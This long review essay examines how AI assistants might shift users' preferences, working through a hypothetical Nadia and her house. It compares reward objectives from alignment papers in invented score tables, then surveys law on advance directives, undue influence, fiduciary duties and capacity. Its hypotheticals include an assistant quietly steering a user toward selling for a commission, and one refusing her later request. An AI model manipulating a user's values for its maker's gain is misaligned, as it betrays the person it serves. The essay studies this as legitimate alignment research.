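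Bob's case is more typical. Each step of influence leaves natural Bob 110 points worse off than inaction would, so no policy that ever influences him can pass. The believer would gain 200 points from each step, but his gains cannot outweigh another version's losses. Any reachable version, however unlikely to exist, can veto an action that is worse for it than inaction, so no version can veto inaction itself.

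Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would probably often recommend it in practice. That seems right when people's values really conflict, though Taylor shows that the rule is not empty. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may be too restrictive. They add that developers might reconsider whether to build an AI for a setting where it can do nothing unambiguously good.

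### Nadia's house as a decision process

The following model, which is not from Carroll and colleagues' paper, applies these definitions to coached Nadia. It reuses the invented scores from the earlier table but treats them as yearly. Attached Nadia scores life with the house 60 and life without it 40, while detached Nadia scores them 30 and 80. Nadia stays attached unless she is coached, which makes her permanently detached. Only detached Nadia asks to sell, and nobody can reverse a sale. The totals cover the ten years after the coaching.

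| Plan | Attached Nadia's total | Detached Nadia's total | Real-time total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching, keep the house | 600 | 300 | 600 |
| Coach her, then refuse to help sell | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Coach her, then help her sell | 400 | 800 | 800 |

Each objective's verdict depends on when the model starts.

| Objective | Starting before the coaching | Starting when she asks to sell |
|---|---|---|
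| Real-time reward | Coach her, then help her sell | Help her sell |
| Final reward | Coach her, then help her sell | Help her sell |
| Initial reward | Keep the house, with or without coaching | Help her sell |
| Natural shifts reward | Keep the house, with or without coaching | Help her sell |
| Constrained real-time reward | Do not coach her | Help her sell |
| Myopic reward | No reason to coach her, but help her sell if she asks | Help her sell |
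| ParetoUD | Keep the house, with or without coaching | Help her sell |

Privileged reward gives whatever answer the chosen Nadia would give. All the other objectives favor the sale if the model starts when she makes her request. By then the attached Nadia is no longer reachable, so she has no veto under ParetoUD, and the "initial" Nadia is the coached one. Developers who set up an assistant to treat each request as a new problem would decide the case in the later self's favor without discussing it.

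Starting earlier also has problems. Real-time reward favors the coaching because detached Nadia gets 80 points a year from a life without the house, while attached Nadia gets only 60 from a life with it. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that if a person can change in only one way, cannot change back, and would score higher on average afterwards, real-time reward favors the change over a long enough horizon. Even if distress from the coaching and the move lowered Nadia's total by 150 points, the extra 20 points a year would make up for it in the eighth year.

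More strangely, ParetoUD permits the assistant to coach Nadia and then refuse to help her, even though she would spend ten years in a house she wants to leave. Both versions of Nadia give this plan the same score as no coaching, because the scores concern only the house. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a preference about which preferences to have. Letting attached Nadia give the coaching itself a negative score would partly fix this, because ParetoUD would then forbid the coaching. That score would be reasonable if "never" meant that nobody should loosen her attachment.

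The sale's finality matters most if the change might not last. Suppose Nadia's attachment might return after a year and then stay. Selling now instead of waiting that year gains her 50 points. But if her attachment returns, she loses 20 points in each of the next ten years, or 200 in all. Under real-time reward, she should wait if the chance of its returning is above one in four. If she could buy the house back at no cost, she would have no reason to wait. ParetoUD is much stricter and would forbid the sale even if the chance were one in a thousand, because attached Nadia would again be reachable.

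For manic Nadia, the chance is close to 100% and the wait is about a month, so under both objectives the assistant should not help her sell yet.

### What the numbers leave out

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energize her, or it can do nothing. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at +10, while energized Diana scores a nudge at +100 and inaction at −100. Bob's case has the same numbers and the same mathematical structure. No single objective that uses only this structure can require the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone.

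Carroll and colleagues grant that the model could in principle tell the two cases apart if it included more information, but they doubt that anyone could elicit and record everything relevant for an assistant that deals with all sorts of situations. In Nadia's case, an assistant that helped her through her grief and one that earned a commission on the sale could produce the same table. Ammann's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate changes in value depends on information the table lacks.

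The inaction baseline is also hard to define. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, but admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Inaction is even harder to define for an assistant that has handled Nadia's correspondence and money for years. It could mean that the assistant never discusses her life, that it answers only factual questions, or that she never had an assistant. Without an assistant, she might have talked to her brother, who might have talked her out of the house by Christmas.

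The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. Suppose both versions of Nadia are reachable when she asks to sell. If inaction means not helping, the sale fails the test of unambiguous desirability because attached Nadia would lose 200 points. If inaction means carrying out requests as usual, refusing fails because detached Nadia would lose 500. The response labeled as inaction passes automatically. Carroll and colleagues think developers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define, but this doesn't settle whether the assistant's refusal counts as inaction.

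### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran presented their alternative, constructive alignment, at a workshop in January 2026. They take it for granted that AI systems will shape what people want, and would have developers limit how they do it. An assistant would try to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate this, within limits that the authors call meta-preferences. Besides approval by the person's final self, which an assistant can produce, there are four:

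- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- Bounded influence limits how far the AI may move a person's preferences from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity requires that the AI not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty means keeping a person's options open when the AI is unsure what they want.

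An assistant that misled Nadia about heating costs would violate epistemic integrity. So might one that told her only true things, but so selectively that her picture became less accurate. Empowerment gives a reason to rent the house out before selling it. Inner coherence is less reassuring, since an assistant could end the conflict between Nadia's attachment and her wish for money by weakening the attachment.

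Bounded influence addresses gradual change more directly than Carroll and colleagues' objectives do. Kanwal and Tran describe one of their limits as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula measures the gap between the person's expected preferences and the baseline at each moment. In the earlier example, the value Nadia places on the house falls from 60 to 30 over a year, or 2.5 points a month. If the baseline is 60 and the largest permitted gap is 10, the coaching reaches the limit in the fourth month and exceeds it in the fifth.

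But a limit on the size of a change does not separate fair changes from unfair ones. An honest conversation about grief might move Nadia by 30 points, and a sales pitch by only five. Kanwal and Tran also do not specify the size of the limits or the baseline, which they think should vary by context. For an educational system, the baseline might be what a human tutor would have done. They acknowledge that minimal intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences are already harmful, as in addiction, and that their framework needs further value judgments about which changes are improvements. The framework could constrain the coaching before Nadia asks to sell, but it does not determine whether the earlier or the later Nadia has authority once she has asked.

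### Assistants that hold people to the past

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a population, rather than one person, in circumstances that keep changing. Each simulated user has values, and the assistant keeps an internal picture of them that it updates from the user's past. The optimal values for the social environment drift over time. Users learn from the environment, but conversations with the assistant pull their values back toward its picture.

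In a simplified version with one user and steady drift, the user's values eventually lag the environment's by the speed of the drift multiplied by (α + λ) / (λw), where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture, and w is how quickly the user learns. With the paper's default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the multiplier is 40. It would be 20 without the pull, so the pull doubles the lag. The paper proves that strengthening a constant pull always increases the combined error of user and assistant.

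Users may not notice, because in the model they use the assistant less only if its picture of them seems wrong, and the gap between that picture and their actual values does not depend on how hard the assistant pulls. User and assistant can therefore fall behind together while the user still trusts the assistant, which the paper calls a trust trap. It suggests updating the picture faster and weakening the pull when the user has fallen far behind.

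This adds a harm of anchoring that Carroll and colleagues' examples leave out, because it builds up across a whole society. But the result depends on assuming that the environment has a best set of values, so that keeping up with it counts as an improvement. Nothing comparable determines whether Nadia should care about her house. The suggested remedy has the same problem, since the assistant would have to know which values are best before it could tell that she had fallen behind.

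The model also leaves out enforcement. Its assistants influence people through conversation but faithfully carry out each request. Its warning applies to an assistant that keeps reminding Nadia how much she used to love the house, but has little bearing on one that declines a single transaction because she had asked it to.

### Beyond preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the idea, common to these models, that an assistant should satisfy some person's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. We can't tell from Nadia's score of 60 for the house whether she wants it for her children or for her memories, but her reason affects whether "never" still serves a purpose.

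They consider a common fix: satisfying the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. This works if she changes her mind because she has learned something. But if her values drift, or she changes them by choice or through a transformation, her later preferences aren't necessarily better informed than her earlier ones. Pettigrew adds up the preferences of her different selves. This requires deciding how much weight to give each self's preferences and, they argue, ignores the practical unity that makes her one person.

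They propose instead aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, that standard is the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants and does not pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It understands that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, lets those values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them, and respects other people. They think chatbot training already partly works this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether it suits their own lives.

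This approach can account for facts that the reward tables omit. A good assistant would not accept a commission from a buyer while discussing the house with Nadia, whatever she thought of the result. It would also treat her instruction as something she had asked it to do, not just as evidence of what she liked that year.

It helps less once she asks to sell. Her old values might take priority over the request, but a good assistant also lets values change, and the request may reflect her new values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim to settle such conflicts. They want the people affected to negotiate the standards for assistants, so whether an assistant should refuse Alice her fast food would depend partly on what those people agreed an assistant is for.

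## What statutes and courts say about binding earlier choices

Legislatures and judges have had to decide when doctors, relatives and business partners may hold someone to an earlier choice. They did not have AI assistants in mind, and most of their rules concern medical treatment rather than property. But hospital staff must be able to apply these rules at short notice, so the rules are more definite than most philosophical writing on the subject.

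### Refusing treatment in advance in England and Wales

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an adult with capacity can refuse a particular treatment in advance. If she later lacks the capacity to consent to it, her refusal counts as if she had just made it with capacity. Doctors who knowingly treat her anyway may have to pay damages and could face criminal charges, according to *Advance Decisions* (Ruck Keene, 2026). One hospital trust paid £45,000 to the family of Brenda Grant after feeding her artificially for 22 months against her written refusal.

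A person can make a spoken advance decision to refuse most treatments. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if the person's life is at risk. Nobody can use an advance decision to demand a treatment.

Under the Act, an advance decision does not apply while someone like coached Nadia has capacity to decide about the treatment. She can also withdraw it at any time while she has capacity to do so, and the withdrawal need not be in writing.

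Dementia is a harder case. The Act also makes an advance decision invalid if the person "has done anything else clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision, but leaves open whether this includes things she does after losing capacity. Ruck Keene describes a narrow reading that excludes them. That reading would clearly separate the self before the loss of capacity from the self after it, and the earlier self could oblige doctors to withhold treatment even while the later self begged for it.

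In *University Hospitals Birmingham v PW*, decided in 2021, Mr Justice Poole held that a person's words, as well as their actions, can invalidate an advance refusal of treatment, whether they speak before or after losing capacity. Mrs W was an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with Alzheimer's disease who was severely anaemic after bleeding from a stomach tumour. Twenty years earlier she had refused blood in advance, even if her life was in danger. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Advance decisions, Jehovah's Witnesses* reports that with a transfusion she could have further treatment and might live for another five to ten years. Since losing capacity, she had sometimes said she would accept blood. Poole found that her refusal was no longer valid.

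He also said that judges should not strain to find an inconsistency, and that an arguable one is not enough. In an earlier case, another judge thought that a patient's fleeting remarks about accepting treatment would not have cancelled a valid refusal. One cheerful comment from Nadia would probably not be enough either, though the same comment every week might be.

The defenders of dementia directives described earlier argue that a patient cannot revoke an instruction she no longer understands. English law partly supports this view. A patient who lacks capacity cannot withdraw her instruction, but her behaviour can still make it invalid.

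This rule also defeats clauses like "even if I ask". A woman known as E, who had severe anorexia, signed a document saying that if she behaved in ways that seemed contrary to it, nobody should treat this as a change of decision. The judge declined to uphold the document for other reasons, but said he would have found that clause invalid. Ruck Keene thinks a court could strike out such a clause and keep the rest. If Nadia's instruction had been about medical treatment, a court would probably have removed the words that mattered most to her.

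A refusal also does not bind if circumstances arise that the person did not anticipate and that would have changed her decision. A lawyer could argue that Margo's contentment was such a circumstance, which is close to Carter's argument for setting her directive aside. Ruck Keene warns that this comes "perilously close to replacing [the patient's] autonomy with paternalism". If being happy with dementia always counted as unforeseen, very few refusals would remain binding.

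Courts also look at how the person came to make the choice. Kitzinger (2025) observed hearings about a 90-year-old woman with dementia who, two years earlier, had signed a refusal of any treatment that required going into hospital. A charity worker had drafted it while visiting her at home. According to her daughter, the woman had not asked for the visit, would not let the visitor read the document back to her, and signed it to get the visitor to leave. The neighbor who signed as a witness had not been in the room. The woman's own lawyer accepted that she had capacity that day. The judge still ruled the refusal invalid in November 2025, and said that her carers should not use it even as evidence of her wishes.

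A safeguard such as an expiry date can also go wrong. A man with motor neurone disease, who could communicate only by moving his eyes, refused life support on a form downloaded from the internet. The form had a box marked "valid until". By the time doubts about the form reached a court, that date was days away and he could no longer communicate a new decision. The judge could uphold his refusal only because a professional had filled in the date without asking him. An expiry date protects someone who will be well enough to renew the commitment, as P will be after an episode of mania, but if someone is losing capacity for good, it can cancel the commitment just when it starts to matter.

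### Asking for compulsory treatment

P wants his doctors to treat him against his will when he becomes manic. He can use an advance decision only to refuse treatment, so it cannot achieve this. Even then, doctors who have detained a patient under the Mental Health Act 1983 can generally give medication that the patient refused in advance, although they can override a refusal of electroconvulsive therapy only in an emergency.

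Parliament changed some of this in the Mental Health Act 2025. The Act defines an advance choice document as a written statement of someone's decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission or treatment, for use if they later lack capacity. Health bodies must arrange for people to get information about these documents and help writing one, and must bear in mind that the year after leaving hospital is a particularly good time to do it. According to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026), clinicians have to consider the document, but patients have no statutory right to one, although a parliamentary committee had recommended creating that right. Another section will require a compelling reason and a second doctor's certificate before anyone gives medication that conflicts with a valid advance refusal.

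The government brought some sections into force in February 2026, but not these two, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gives no date for the rest. Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* (2026) reproduces an answer in which a minister promised to consult the public on the accompanying code of practice in early 2027. P can already write down that he wants doctors to assess him for admission as soon as he starts talking fast, but two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree that he needs to be in hospital.

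Of the three countries that Scholten and colleagues compare, only the Netherlands has a statute written for self-binding directives. It works in steps:

1. A person aged 16 or over, who has capacity, writes the directive together with the professional who treats them.
2. An independent doctor assesses their capacity.
3. The directive sets out the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment, the treatment itself, how long it may last at most, and when it must stop.
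4. When those circumstances arise, the treatment still needs legal authorization.

The last step can take more than four weeks. Nadia's manic episode will be over in about a month, so permission to treat her could arrive after she is well and the house is gone. Dutch law has most of the protections that Standing and Lawlor wanted, but the extra check can delay treatment, and the reason for having a directive is to get treated early.

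German law gives advance directives more force than English law does, but it does not allow self-binding. A German patient can refuse or consent to treatment in advance, for mental as well as physical illness, and doctors may not override her directive on the grounds that something else would be better for her. But if she objects at the time, they can treat her only if she meets the ordinary legal criteria for involuntary treatment, even if her directive sets other criteria. She could therefore stop her doctors from giving her a drug, but she could not make them give it to her over her objection a week earlier than the law allows. Service users and relatives interviewed for *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* wanted this earlier treatment to be possible. One user, recalling a manic episode in which colleagues had tried and failed to arrange a legal guardian, said, "I really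 destroyed a lot of things".

### Requests to die after losing capacity

The Dutch euthanasia law of 2002 lets a doctor act on a written request from a patient who can no longer express her will. In 2016 a doctor did so for a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. She had written that she did not want to live in a home for people with dementia, but also that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. In the nursing home, she sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes said not yet. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. During the procedure she started to get up, and her family held her while the doctor finished.

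Prosecutors argued that the doctor should have tried to find out whether the patient still wanted to die. A court in The Hague disagreed, and in April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court held that a doctor may follow an earlier written request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia who can no longer confirm it. The request must cover that situation, and the law's other conditions must be met, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor may interpret the request in light of what else is known about the patient's wishes and need not follow its literal wording. But the doctor must not go ahead if the patient's behavior or words show that her condition is not the one she had in mind when she wrote the request.

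Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical aid in dying since 30 October 2024. Someone with a serious, incurable illness that will take away her capacity can make a request while she still has it. With a professional's help, she describes the symptoms that should trigger the aid, and she signs before a notary or two witnesses. She may also name a trusted person to report the symptoms when they appear. Later, two professionals must agree that she has the symptoms and is suffering unbearably. If she then refuses, they must respect her refusal, even though she no longer has capacity. When the scheme began, Canada's federal criminal law still did not permit such requests, and the Quebec government told prosecutors not to charge professionals who followed the provincial rules.

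Staff in Quebec would have had to stop if they took the Dutch patient's movement for a refusal. Neither system would end Margo's life, because she is happy. Dworkin thought her old convictions were reason enough to let her die, but both legislatures require present suffering as well. (An English refusal of treatment needs no suffering, so it could still bind her doctors if nothing she did clearly contradicted it.)

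### The objection from the disability convention

Nearly all these rules apply only once someone has lost capacity. The United Nations committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities objects to this. In 2014 it stated that governments may not limit anyone's legal capacity, the power to make legally recognized decisions, because of an assessment of their mental abilities. The committee supports planning ahead, but it wants the person who writes a directive to specify when it takes effect, with no test of mental capacity. It also opposes compulsory psychiatric treatment. In its view, a self-binding directive lets doctors use force on a disabled person who is refusing treatment, which they could not do to anyone else.

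The psychiatrist George Szmukler replies that the convention protects a person's "will and preferences", and that the two can conflict. He takes a person's will to be her deeply held and fairly stable values, and her preferences to be what she wants at the moment. On this reading, holding Nadia to her instruction while she is manic would respect her will over a passing preference. Others add that a capacity test does not discriminate if doctors apply it to everyone, with or without a diagnosis.

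This is a reasonable answer for mania, where Nadia's stable values will return in a month. In dementia, somebody has to decide whether the old values are still her will, and the convention doesn't cover how. The committee's suggestion about triggers is useful in both cases. Nadia could tell her assistant to refuse any sale after three nights without sleep, which it could do without judging her state of mind. But it would still be refusing her while she objected, so the committee's concern about force would apply if she had no other way to sell.

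### Undue influence

Courts apply a separate doctrine, undue influence, when someone else may have changed a person's mind.

Courts apply the doctrine of undue influence cautiously in medicine. Ruck Keene quotes a judge who pointed out that every decision results from some influence, as when a surgeon's advice persuades a patient to have an operation. Influence becomes undue only when someone else's pressure moves the patient further from her own wishes than the law will accept. The judge could suggest no more precise test. The Mental Capacity Act does not mention undue influence in its rules on advance decisions, but Ruck Keene strongly suspects that a court would find a way not to enforce a refusal that a vulnerable person had made under pressure.

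The doctrine is more detailed in disputes about property. In *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807), a widow had given land to a clergyman who managed her affairs. Lord Eldon thought the question was "how the intention was produced", not whether she had known what she was doing. English courts now ask whether one person had placed trust in another and whether the transaction calls for an explanation. If both are true, the person who benefits has to show that the other decided freely, usually by proving that the other had independent advice.

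Coached Nadia trusts her assistant, so a court would want an explanation if she sold the house at a low price to a company owned by the assistant's maker. It would not need one if she sold to a stranger at the market price, even if a year of coaching had produced her wish to sell. The doctrine also does not support her old instruction, because a court that set the sale aside would return the house to her, and she would be free to sell it again the following week.

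Judges have considered later approval too. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood whose rules discouraged her from seeking outside advice, and had given it her property. She left and, about six years later, sued to recover what remained. The Court of Appeal thought the sisterhood had unduly influenced her, but most of the judges held that she had waited too long and had in effect accepted the gift. Her silence counted against her because by then she was free of the influence and could get advice. Nadia's gladness would likewise be better evidence if she had spent some time without the assistant.

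### Fiduciary duties and AI assistants

Fiduciary duties apply from the start of a relationship, whereas undue influence usually comes up after a transaction. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has undertaken to act for another person and has discretion over that person's important interests. Because the other person cannot easily check what the fiduciary does, the law requires more than ordinary honesty.

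Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies owe fiduciary duties to people who use their AI assistants over long periods. The company controls the assistant's training, memory and personality, none of which users can inspect, and users come to rely on the assistant. In Lange's view, the duty arises because the company also designs the assistant to present itself as acting for the user, which amounts to an undertaking to do so, whatever the terms of service say. Control and reliance would not be enough by themselves, since an employer has power over employees without being their fiduciary.

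Four duties follow, and each would have applied during Nadia's year of coaching.

- Loyalty forbids the company to put its own interests ahead of hers. A commission on house sales is an obvious conflict, and so is training the assistant to keep her talking.
- Care includes a duty to find out. Nadia could hardly notice a slow change in what she valued by reading one conversation at a time, but the company could look for that pattern across many users.
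- Candour means telling her what she needs to know to protect herself, both at the start and when something important changes.
- Good faith limits the company's reasons for altering the assistant. If an update made it always obey the latest instruction, the company would need a reason consistent with what she had relied on it to do, and candour would require it to warn her.

A fiduciary can breach the duty of loyalty without causing harm. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a business she profits from is in the wrong even if the investment does well. Likewise, a company that steered Nadia toward a sale for the commission would be in the wrong even if she was happy in her new flat. This avoids a problem with later approval, because the breach depends on what influenced the company's decisions and not on how Nadia feels about the result.

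Lange thinks companies should remove a conflict of interest if they can, keep it from affecting their judgment if they can't, and stop the activity if they can do neither. Separate teams, outside reviewers and records of decisions would help keep a conflict from affecting judgment. Lange thinks this is harder for assistants than for financial advisers, because an adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas a company may train an assistant directly on how long people keep using it.

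The proposal has weaknesses. Lange notes that critics of an earlier plan to treat online platforms as fiduciaries doubted that anyone could enforce it on that scale, and feared that the label would replace stronger regulation. Lange responds by covering only long-term assistants and offering the duties as a supplement to regulation. The duties are standards for how companies organize themselves, and do not give Nadia a right to sue. Monitoring for gradual harm also means watching users more closely, which Lange admits is a form of power over them. Even a perfectly loyal company would have to decide what its assistant should do when Nadia asks to sell, since both the earlier instruction and the new request are hers.

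### Should a changed promisor be released?

Under contract law, people who come to regret a deal normally still have to keep it or pay for breaking it. Matsumura (2014), in *Binding Future Selves*, found that American courts had begun to make exceptions for agreements about parenthood.

In *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a Massachusetts couple having fertility treatment signed forms giving any frozen embryos to the wife if they separated. They had twins and later divorced. The wife asked for the four remaining embryos, and the husband objected. In 2000 the state's highest court held that the forms were not a binding agreement between them. It added that it would not have enforced even a clear agreement, because nobody should have to become a parent against their will. New York's highest court had enforced another couple's form two years earlier.

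Matsumura thinks the Massachusetts reasoning, which he calls the "different selves rationale," fails. If decisions about parenthood are too personal for an earlier self to control, the husband's first decision was just as personal as his second, and the court gave no reason for preferring the second. The same reasoning might also let a criminal escape punishment by having a change of mind. Matsumura argues that people lead continuous lives partly by making commitments about the future, so a court that always follows the latest preference takes something away from them.

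Bagchi (2018), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, defends the later self without claiming that it is a different person. People change their minds because they go on thinking, and they exercise agency as much in acting on new conclusions as they did in making the promise. The legal philosopher Dori Kimel had suggested that promises favor the lasting, important parts of a life over passing whims. Bagchi replies that people also revise their values, relationships and plans for life. People differ in whether they prize constancy or growth, and a liberal state should not use contract law to take sides. It should therefore have reasons for enforcing a contract other than the fact that someone promised.

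Bagchi does not think people may change their minds at other people's expense. Another common reason to hold someone to a promise is that somebody relied on it. The wife in Massachusetts, for example, had gone through years of treatment. Nobody has relied on Nadia's promise to keep the house, unless she also made it to her children, so if the assistant releases her, no one else loses anything they had a right to. That removes the most practical argument for holding her to it, but as Matsumura points out, calling the later preference the true one still needs a reason.

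### A body and a house

Courts are much more willing to hold people to earlier decisions about their property than about their bodies. If Nadia signs a contract to sell her house and then changes her mind, an English court will usually order her to complete the sale. No court would order her to have an operation because she agreed to it last month. Doctors can sometimes give psychiatric treatment to a detained patient who has capacity and refuses, but this power is based on the patient's current illness and the risks it creates, not on earlier consent.

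Nadia's refusal to sell is about property, so the strong protection for bodies does not settle her case. English property law gives her few ways to bind only herself. She can appoint an attorney to manage her money, but can revoke the appointment while she has capacity. She can put the house in a trust for her own benefit, but under *Saunders v Vautier* (1841) a sole beneficiary who is an adult with capacity can end the trust and take the property back. To bind herself more firmly, she would have to give someone else an interest in the house, for instance by making her children part owners, who could then refuse to sell in their own right.

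An AI assistant has no such interest, so its refusal would rest entirely on her authorization. Its maker could still borrow safeguards from these laws. It could require an independent check when she gives the instruction, as in the Netherlands, and a description of the circumstances she has in mind, as in Quebec. It could also require that she get advice from someone with nothing to gain before she cancels. If the maker let the assistant block a sale indefinitely while she had capacity and objected, it would claim more power over her house than English law gives a trustee who holds it only for her.

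## How capacity is assessed and what the assessment misses

Under most laws on advance decisions, an earlier instruction takes effect only once the person has lost capacity, so someone, usually a doctor, has to talk to her and judge whether she has. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, notes that most jurisdictions presume capacity unless there is evidence that the person lacks it, for instance because of a mental disorder.

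### Four abilities and one decision

The same review finds broad agreement that capacity consists of understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. The English statutory test is similar, but also requires that the person can retain the information. The table shows how an assessor might examine these abilities if Nadia wanted to sell her house, with answers she might give.

| Ability | Question | Manic | Dementia | Coached |
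|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What happens if you sell? | Explains it correctly | Loses the thread | Explains it correctly |
| Appreciation | What would that mean for you? | Is certain the business cannot fail | Expects to go on living there | Says where she would live and what she would give up |
| Reasoning | Why sell rather than rent it out? | Talks fast and skips the risks | Cannot compare the two | Compares the two |
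| Expressing a choice | What do you want to do? | Sell today | Sell | Sell |

Appreciation, the ability to apply information to oneself, is easy to confuse with understanding. When Nadia is manic, she may be able to explain that people in manic episodes often sell things and regret it, yet still be sure that this doesn't apply to her.

Assessors judge capacity one decision at a time because each decision requires a person to understand different things. To sell a house, Nadia has to think about offers, debts and where to live afterwards. To choose which of her children should manage her money, she mainly has to know her children. If assessors made a single judgment about her overall capacity, she could lose the right to make that choice because she can no longer manage the sale of a house. The time of the assessment matters too, since a woman with dementia may be able to follow a conversation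 at ten in the morning but not at six in the evening.

### Whether graver decisions need more ability

Legal systems tend to set a higher standard for capacity when an intervention is more complex, more severe or longer-lasting, according to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*. Few people would object to raising the standard for complexity, because a complicated decision takes more ability. Raising it for severity is harder to justify. The usual reason is that a mistake about capacity does more harm if the patient may die or lose her home, so doctors should be harder to satisfy.

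Capacity then depends on which answer Nadia gives, even though she is comparing the same two options with the same mental abilities either way. She might have enough capacity to keep the house, since she can reconsider next year, but not enough to sell it.

Vellinga and Ederveen (2004), in *Wilsbekwaamheid*, describe a 35-year-old man with insulin-dependent diabetes, alcohol misuse, a memory disorder, and dementia after a coma caused by low blood sugar. His capacity was assessed twice, and both times the judgment of his abilities became mixed up with concern about what might happen to him. They argue that assessors should keep the two separate.

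That seems right, and a doctor can still be careful. Before a house sale, she can interview Nadia a second time or bring in a colleague to be more certain that Nadia has the ordinary level of ability, without requiring a higher level.

### How far assessors agree

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment is a widely used aid. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, a systematic review, describes it as a structured interview on fixed topics that clinicians can adapt to different illnesses. The clinician explains the patient's condition and the treatment on offer, and checks what the patient has understood. Then the clinician explores whether the patient thinks the information applies to her, how she is weighing the options, and what she chooses. The clinician rates each ability separately and uses the ratings to reach a yes-or-no judgment about capacity.

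Gergel and Owen point out that assessors who work this way agree very well, even on wards where mania is common. In research they cite, two interviewers saw the same 55 psychiatric patients between one and seven days apart, and their judgments agreed with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If each interviewer found that half the patients lacked capacity, they would agree on about half of the patients by chance, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean that they agreed on about 91%. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* also reports excellent agreement between raters on every part of the interview, for patients on a psychiatric ward in a general hospital.

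Doctors are less likely to agree about a person's capacity when they have no set procedure for assessing it. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* warns that physicians' judgments about people with Alzheimer's disease can differ greatly for this reason.

Doctors also disagree about capacity when the problem lies in what the patient cares about. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* reports how 223 physicians in Japan, Britain and the United States judged the same written case. Thirty-one thought the patient had full capacity, 123 thought it was diminished, and 69 thought she had none. The proportion who found no capacity ranged from 23% in Japan to 35% in the United States, a difference that could be due to chance, so the disagreement was mostly among doctors within each country. The physicians read a description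 instead of conducting a structured interview, which may explain some of the disagreement. But a person with anorexia may know exactly what starvation does to the body and still put being thin first, and the four abilities give a doctor little guidance on how to judge capacity in that case.

Nor does agreement show that assessors are correct. Two clinicians who ask the same questions will miss the same things.

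### How often people lack capacity

Estimates of how many people lack capacity depend heavily on whom researchers study. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* describes a review of 37 studies of psychiatric patients, in which a median of 29% lacked capacity to decide about treatment. The middle half of the studies ranged from 22% to 44%.

Records from ordinary hospital practice give higher figures. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* reports that staff found a lack of capacity in 1,101 admissions, or 63.6% of those they assessed. The figure was 69% for bipolar disorder and 29% for personality disorders. However, staff recorded assessments for only about 12% of the bipolar admissions, presumably choosing patients they were already worried about. Such selection could help explain why staff found that 53% of the patients they assessed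 with depression or neurotic disorders lacked capacity, whereas an early research study that interviewed 92 people in hospital with major depression found an impairment in at least one ability in 22 (24%).

Many patients never have their capacity assessed. *Managing Dual Diagnosis Patients and the Importance of Assessing Capacity* found a recorded assessment for only 34.9% of 696 acute psychiatric admissions at one London center. An instruction that takes effect when a person loses capacity is of little use if nobody checks whether they have lost it.

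### Early mania

The timing of a capacity assessment matters a great deal for someone with bipolar disorder. Gergel and Owen describe capacity as complete between episodes, falling as mania builds, and returning as the person recovers, often within about a month. Capacity is usually lost and regained gradually, so nobody can say exactly when either happened. A manic person's mood and opinions also shift within an episode, and she may sound coherent and even insightful for an hour. Gergel and Owen warn assessors not to mistake this for recovery.

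The early days of an episode are the most difficult. P's family often notice and tell his clinical team. But P turns down treatment and appears to have any risks under control, so the team usually concludes that he is not ill enough for compulsory treatment. He cannot correct them, because in his words "everything seems so real you think that you are well".

Nadia could pass an assessment at this point. Suppose she is sleeping five hours instead of seven, knows what the house is worth and has a business plan with sensible headings. A doctor who has never met her would see an energetic woman with an idea. Her daughter knows that Nadia has only ever wanted to start a business in the weeks before she went into hospital. Gergel and Owen explain the difference by distinguishing consistency at one moment from consistency over time. Early in an episode, a person's beliefs, values and behavior may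 fit together well but clash with how she has been for most of her life. An interview about the present decision can easily miss the clash.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) say in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* that the main obstacle to these directives is the difficulty of being sure that capacity is impaired when doctors intervene early in an episode. Standing and Lawlor proposed enforcing the contract even if a spiraling patient might pass the capacity test. Gergel and Owen would keep the test, but the directive would describe how the patient's episodes begin, and assessors would have to use that description when deciding whether she still has capacity.

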